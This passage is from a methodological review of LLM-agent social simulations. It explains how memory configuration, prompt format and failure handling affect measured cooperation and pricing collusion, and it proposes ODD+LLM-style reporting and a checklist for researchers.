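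The separate note-writing call matters because an agent that never sees results has nothing useful to write down. When the history is turned off, the pricing call should hide the agent's own past sales and profits as well as all past prices, because sales reveal what the rival did. When the notes are turned off, neutral text can replace them.

Every pricing call should also include the demand formula or a table of profits. In one of the prompts from Fish and colleagues, the agent learns that a unit costs $1 and that no customer would pay more than $4.51. An agent with no memory and no other information might guess a price halfway between the two, about $2.76, which is far above the monopoly price and would look like extreme collusion.

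The average prices can then be compared with the two benchmarks:

| History and notes | History only | Notes only | Neither | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | A pricing habit or a failure to optimise |
| High | High | Low | Low | The price history keeps prices high |
| High | Low | High | Low | The notes keep prices high |
| High | High | High | Low | Either kind of memory is enough |
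| High | Low | Low | Low | High prices need both |
| Low | Low | Low | High | Memory helps the sellers learn to compete |

If prices are high in every condition, the experimenter can tell the agent that its rival will always charge 1.92, which makes the most profitable price about 1.66. If the agent still charges 1.92, it is following a habit or failing to optimise. If it charges 1.66, it can optimise, so its high prices in the other conditions need another explanation, such as that it expected its rival to reason the same way.

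If high prices depend on memory, the next step is to test whether sellers punish price cuts. The experimenter runs two copies of a game with prices near 1.92, forcing one seller to charge 1.66 for a single period in one copy and leaving the other unchanged. Punishment is strong enough to deter cheating if the cheater's later losses exceed its gain of about 7.4. Repeating the test with neither kind of memory is a useful check, because the rival can't know about the cut and any difference between the copies should be noise.

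Running all four conditions from the start shows whether high prices can develop without memory. Starting them from a saved game with high prices, as in Cahyono's experiment, shows whether memory keeps prices high. With 20 runs per condition, running all four from the start for 300 periods takes 96,000 model calls. Playing 20 games for 200 periods and then continuing each one under all four conditions for 50 more periods takes 32,000 calls.

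When comparing two models, researchers should report how far each model's prices fall without memory, as well as its prices with memory. Suppose one model's average price falls from 1.80 to 1.50 without memory, and another's falls from 1.90 to 1.88. The first model's larger drop is much better evidence of collusion, even though the second model charges more.

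## Reporting a memory configuration

Judging the fishery and pricing claims often depended on details that the papers don't give, such as how GovSim's code chooses an agent's "key memories". Researchers who build simulations with rule-based agents have had a standard template for describing their models since 2006, the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts and Details). A recent extension adapts it to language-model agents.

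### From ODD to ODD+LLM

An agent-based model simulates many separate agents that follow rules, so that researchers can study the resulting group pattern. An ODD description covers the model's purpose, its agents and their variables, the order of events, the design concepts, the starting conditions, the input data and the submodels, which are the rules or equations for behaviour. Another modeller should be able to rebuild the model from the description and get the same results.

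A language-model agent has no such equations. *ODD+LLM*, by Downes and two co-authors at Amazon Web Services, keeps the original template and adds five blocks, which cover the agent's architecture, its identity, the model settings, the model calls and the validation. For memory, an author has to state:

- **Stores:** every place that holds information about the past, such as an event log or a notes file.
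- **Write rule:** what the code adds to each store, and when.
- **Retrieval rule:** the scoring formula, its constants and the number of memories it returns.
- **Serialization:** how the code turns stored data into text, for example as a table, as sentences or as JSON (a structured text format for data).
- **History policy:** how much of the past goes into the prompt, as a number. "The top-ranked memories" leaves the number open.
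- **Truncation or summarization:** what the code cuts or condenses, and at what length.
- **Token budget:** how long the prompt may get, and what the code drops first.
- **Carry-over:** which outputs of one step enter the next step, and in what form.
- **Failed outputs:** how the code extracts a move from the reply, how often it retries, what it does after the last failure, what the other agents then see, and how often this happens.

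A complex agent calls the model for several purposes, such as acting, reflecting and summarizing. ODD+LLM requires a full record only for the call that produces the agent's behaviour, plus a list of the others. This is sensible in general but unsuitable for memory studies, because the reflection and summary calls write the text that the agent later acts on. A study of cooperation should document those calls just as fully.

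### What 28 papers leave open

Downes used the protocol to review 28 simulations from 2023 to 2026. For each item, the question was whether someone who had only the paper and its linked materials could determine the setting or would have to guess. These are the results for the items closest to memory:

| Number of papers | Fully specified | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning stored data into text | 11 | 6 | 5 |
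| Order and placement of prompt parts | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| History policy | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Truncation or summarization | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Token budget | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Retries after a failed output | 0 | 4 | 23 |
| Action after the last failure | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| Failure rate | 0 | 2 | 25 |

Some rows add up to fewer than 28 because the review leaves out papers where an item didn't apply or the coder couldn't obtain the materials. None of the papers fully specified its main model call. On a scale from 0 to 2, they averaged 1.63 for the agent's general architecture and 0.90 for the details of the call. The papers usually explain what kind of memory their agents have, but often omit how it reaches the prompt.

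The review also counts open decision points, meaning choices that two programmers could make differently without contradicting the paper. The GPT-4 study by Akata and colleagues has 10, the fewest of the 28 studies. Fontana and colleagues' study of random opponents has 13, and GovSim has 20. The average is about 25. If every open point were an either/or choice, 10 would allow 1,024 versions of a study and 20 would allow more than a million, although most versions would probably behave alike. Downes doesn't list the points, so a reader can't tell how many of GovSim's 20 concern memory.

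Good documentation doesn't make a study's conclusion sound, but it helps readers judge whether it is. Akata and colleagues described their set-up better than anyone else in the review. Their description lets readers see that the paper can't show whether GPT-4 holds a grudge, because the researchers always showed the model the full history of the game.

The review has limits, most of which Downes acknowledges. One person did all the coding with a new rubric, and nobody has checked whether a second coder would agree. The headline figure, that papers leave 77% of the prompt-building and output-handling items at least partly open, is therefore rough. It also gives every item equal weight. A token budget could decide which memories survive in a simulated town that runs for weeks, but it hardly matters in a ten-round game whose prompt never comes near the limit. Most importantly, there is no evidence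 yet that people rebuild a simulation more accurately from an ODD+LLM record than from an ordinary paper. Downes proposes testing this next.

### The naming game

To find out whether unclear details change results, Downes rebuilt a published naming game with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each round, two of 24 agents choose the letter M or Q. Each gains 100 points if they match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and over time the whole group settles on one letter. Downes changed one detail at a time and ran each version with 20 seeds.

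| Version | Runs that settled on M (%) | Rounds until 95% of choices matched | Lean towards M in single prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: table, newest first | 35 | 16.1 | +0.200 |
| History as sentences | 45 | 15.6 | +0.063 |
| History as JSON | 30 | 17.6 | −0.040 |
| Table, oldest first | 45 | 19.9 | +0.021 |
| First-person wording | 100 | 5.3 | −0.243 |

The prompt's wording was the change that mattered. The original study asks the model to predict, as an outside observer, what a player will choose. If a programmer overlooks this and writes "you are playing", every run ends on M and gets there about three times as fast.

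The format and order of the memory made no detectable difference to where the groups ended up, but 20 runs per version are enough to reliably detect only a very large difference. If the true rate in one version was 35%, the rate in the other had to be about 77% or higher for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

The last column of the table comes from a more sensitive test. Downes showed the model pairs of short histories that were identical except that M and Q were swapped, and measured how much more often it chose M in one than Q in the other. Switching from a table to JSON changed this difference by 0.24. With 300 replies per history, that is about four standard errors, so the format probably did change how the model read its memory. The group runs may have been too noisy to show the effect. Single prompts also predicted the group outcome poorly, since the model leaned towards Q when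 given the first-person version in a single prompt, but the groups using that version settled on M every time.

Two studies of the prisoner's dilemma examine the choice between cooperating and defecting, which choosing between two letters doesn't test either.

### Why small effects of format don't settle the matter

In May, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argued that a claim from a simulation should be no stronger than the checks behind it. They followed this in October with a larger set of experiments. In both papers, agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. The researchers varied the layout of a short persona (a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff), the description of the game, and the way the prompt presents past rounds. The history came as a table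 or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. When two copies of the same model played each other, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, found these largest differences:

| Largest difference in cooperation (points) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
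| Game description | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Memory representation | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Memory representation had the smallest effect in three of the four models. Downes cites the May results as independent support for the naming game. This evidence is not enough to conclude that memory is a minor setting that authors can leave out of the paper.

The test for Gemini was too imprecise for a gap of 13.8 points to be statistically significant. The true gap could be close to zero or above 20 points.

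The agents may also have had little to remember. All the memory tests used the plain-prose persona, and GPT-5.2 agents with that persona cooperated in 98.2% of their decisions when they played each other. A history of almost entirely mutual cooperation reads much the same as a table or as a story. The bullet-point persona, which brought cooperation down to 23.0%, would have produced histories with far more defections. (The persona versions differ slightly in wording as well as layout, so format may not account for the whole 75-point gap.) The May paper partly answers this objection. Ye and colleagues also tested agents against scripted opponents that always defected or chose at random, and most differences in cooperation were below 10 points there too.

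The most important reason is that a table and a paragraph can contain the same facts, whereas a longer window adds facts and different content replaces them. Lengthening the window and changing its content both had large effects in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used windows of up to 80 rounds. A ten-round game can't test windows anywhere near that long, because an agent never has more than nine past rounds to see.

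Summary statistics may matter more when the memory window is short, because they would still reflect defections too old to fall within it, like the running totals in the experiments by Fontana and colleagues.

The October paper has some evidence, from a different simulation, that memory length can matter where format doesn't. Ye and colleagues had 100 agents post and reply on a simulated social network and measured how strongly the agents kept to others who shared their opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the number of remembered rounds shifted this measure by 0.063 to 0.092 in three models, all statistically significant, but by only 0.009 in GPT-5.2. In May, when their main results came from GPT-5.2 alone, they had listed the number of remembered rounds among the settings with small or no effects, so a reader relying on that list could have overlooked a setting that mattered for the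 other three models.

Both papers also include TRAILS, a taxonomy of things to check that separates changes to the simulated system from changes in how a prompt presents it. The distinction is useful, but the taxonomy applies it inconsistently to memory. It lists "last-*k* memory" as a change to the system, but showing the last three turns instead of the full history as a change of presentation. Cutting a history to three turns removes information, so it should also count as a change to the system. Otherwise a researcher could test a few layouts, find little difference, and report that the result is robust to memory.

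Ye and colleagues also advise researchers who claim that cooperation is a stable equilibrium to check the persona and the game description before they check memory representation. In their view, memory representation only affects how the agent recalls its history. This advice is reasonable for the layout of the history but would be a mistake for its length and content, because whether cooperation is stable depends on how agents respond to what has already happened.

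### What broader standards require

Two broader efforts to raise standards in this field barely address how much an agent should remember. *Validation Is the Central Challenge for Generative Social Simulation*, by Larooij and Törnberg, reviews 35 papers and, in Downes's summary, finds systematic gaps in validation. Validation here means checking that a simulation resembles the society it is supposed to represent. It doesn't establish whether anyone else could rebuild the agents' memory, because a simulation might match human data closely with a memory rule that only its programmer knows.

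*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers against six principles: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. The memory principle requires agents to keep and update an internal state over time, so that they absorb information instead of rephrasing it. The auditors applied a much weaker rule, under which a study fails only if each agent acts once or if nothing carries over between rounds. A study can therefore pass by pasting the last few moves into the prompt.

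Most cooperation studies pass. The rates are 92.3% for studies of cooperation, reciprocity and trust, 95.5% for public goods and common-pool resources, and 95.7% for market simulations. But the rule treats a window of two rounds the same as one of 80, even though that difference can determine whether a model mostly cooperates or mostly doesn't. The five studies that the auditors re-ran don't help here, because none of those experiments isolated the effect of memory.

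Following the principle can weaken the studies discussed here. A pricing study, for example, needs a condition with no memory to tell collusion from habit, but that condition would violate the principle. The audit allows for this to some extent, since its principles apply to claims about human behaviour and exclude studies that examine only how a group of machines behaves. Researchers who study AI agents for their own sake can therefore use agents without memory, as long as they report it.

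Another of the six principles is unawareness, which only 17.3% of the studies of strategic games and social dilemmas met. In the rest, at least half of the six models tested could identify from the instructions what the experiment was about. A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may recall advice about it from its training, and no ablation of the architecture can remove that kind of memory.

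### The case against more reporting rules

Fifteen items for every model call is a lot to ask of authors who already have checklists to fill in. Downes replies that each item records a choice the programmer has already made, so the configuration file that runs the simulation can also serve as the record. That was true for the naming game. Downes hasn't measured how much work the protocol would be for other authors, and an agent with nine different calls, some of them inside a third-party library, would surely take longer to document.

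A related complaint is that robustness checks cost too much for small laboratories. Ye and colleagues respond by tying the amount of checking to the claim. An exploratory study needs little, an explanation of why cooperation arises needs more, and advice to policymakers needs the most. They also ask researchers to list what they did not check. Such a list takes almost no work, and neither does reporting a memory configuration. Writing "the prompt shows the last ten rounds" takes one line, while finding out what happens with five or 20 takes a new set of runs. A small laboratory can therefore report its memory configuration even if it can't afford to test others.

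The hardest objection is that companies can silently update a model under the same name, so even with the most careful description, researchers may not be able to reproduce the result a year later. Some interfaces provide a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the exact build that produced a reply, but none of the 28 papers in Downes's review reported it. Downes couldn't report it for the naming game either, because Amazon's service doesn't provide it.

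The two papers by Ye and colleagues report conflicting results that are hard to explain. In May, GPT-5.2 agents on the social network kept more to their own side when they saw more posts at a time, and making them active more often had no significant effect. In October, the activity rate had an effect, but the number of posts hardly mattered. The reversal could be due to a model update, different settings, revised code, chance, or the switch from unpaired to paired statistical tests.

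A memory record helps researchers identify a model update. If someone sends the saved prompts to the same model a year later and the replies differ by more than sampling noise, the model or the company's service has changed. If the replies are the same but a new simulation gives a different cooperation rate, the cause is more likely to be in the code around the model. Without the saved prompts, researchers can't tell these cases apart. Updates are much less of a problem with open-weight models, because researchers can keep a copy.

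Publishing the code doesn't replace a written description of the memory configuration. Code is better than any description for rerunning the simulation, but it's a poor way to tell a reader what happened. The original naming-game study published its code and prompts, and Downes still ended up with a different temperature from the one in the study's supplement. A written description also gives readers something to check the results against, as with the unclear length of the games Liu and colleagues ran.

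The easiest useful step is to publish the complete prompts from a few rounds of one run, such as the first, the second and a late one. These show the format, order, length and any stray information about the past, even if the paper's description is incomplete or wrong. Ye and colleagues already log the full prompt and raw reply for every decision.

### A worked example

The record below describes the May paper's prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a model. The details of the history text come from the October paper, which describes the same game. "Not stated" means the May paper doesn't give the information.

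| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs | 30 per condition, 10 rounds each |
| Models | GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2; exact builds not stated |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3, top-p 0.95 |
| Store | A list of past rounds, worded from each player's side |
| Added after each round | Both moves and both payoffs |
| Retrieval | None |
| History shown | Apparently all earlier rounds, so at most nine |
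| Order | Oldest first |
| Format | Table or sentences, depending on the condition |
| Other traces of the past | In half of the memory conditions: cooperation rates, total and average payoffs, counts of joint outcomes |
| The agent's earlier reasons | Not part of the history text |
| Truncation or summarization | None apparent |
| Token budget | Not stated |
| History text in round 1 | Not stated |
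| Expected reply | JSON with an action and a brief reason |
| Retries | One; whether the prompt changes is not stated |
| Action after the last failure | Defect |
| What the partner then sees | Not stated; presumably an ordinary defection |
| Failure rate | Logged for every decision, but no figure given |

Most of the gaps are harmless. The prompts are too short for a token budget to matter, and the text for round 1 can directly affect only the opening move. The missing failure rate is more serious. Ye and colleagues call defection a conservative default, and it does avoid discarding whole games. In a study of cooperation, however, it means that a formatting error counts as a defection, which then presumably stays in both players' histories until the end of the game.

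Suppose that 1% of decisions still fail after the retry. Two players make 20 decisions in ten rounds, so the chance of at least one false defection is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%$$

A game of 500 rounds would almost certainly include false defections, about ten of them. A longer window can make them more harmful because it keeps each one in view for longer. A model that makes more formatting errors could therefore look more hostile as its memory grows, even if it treats its partner no differently. A default of cooperation would bias the result in the opposite direction. A study can report its failure rate in half a sentence, as the naming game study did with 127 failures in about 32,000 calls.

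The same form would help readers of the swarm study by Hishiki and colleagues. The line for "other traces of the past" would show at a glance that the study's memory-free agents still had some information about their neighbours, and the lines for the default action and the failure rate would help readers judge the unusual result for Gemma 3 4B.

### A checklist

The order below reflects how likely each item is to change a cooperation result. This order is a judgement, because the evidence for different items comes from different games and models.

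1. **How many past rounds does the agent see, and how long is the game?** Give both numbers, and say whether anyone varied the window.
2. **What exactly do the instructions and the persona say?** Print them in full. They aren't part of memory, but a change of layout in the persona alone can move cooperation by 75 points, which is enough to swamp a comparison of memories between two studies.
3. **Where does the visible past come from?** It may come from games between copies of the same model, from a scripted partner, from another model's games or from the experimenter's imagination.
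4. **Does the model reason before it moves, and does it see its earlier reasoning later?** Check the number of tokens it generates as well as the instruction.
5. **Which stored texts did a model write?** For plans, reflections and summaries, name the model that wrote them, print its prompt, state when it runs, and publish a sample.
6. **What else reveals the past?** Look for point totals, current choices, shared message logs, and laws or agreements that the code enforces.
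7. **What happens when the code can't read a reply?** Give the default action and the failure rate for each model and memory condition.
8. **How does retrieval choose memories?** Give the formula, the weights and the number of memories. This item moves up to third place for agents in simulated towns.
9. **Did any prompt reach its length limit?** If not, one sentence is enough. If so, say what the code dropped.
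10. **In what format and order does the history appear?** One complete prompt answers this.
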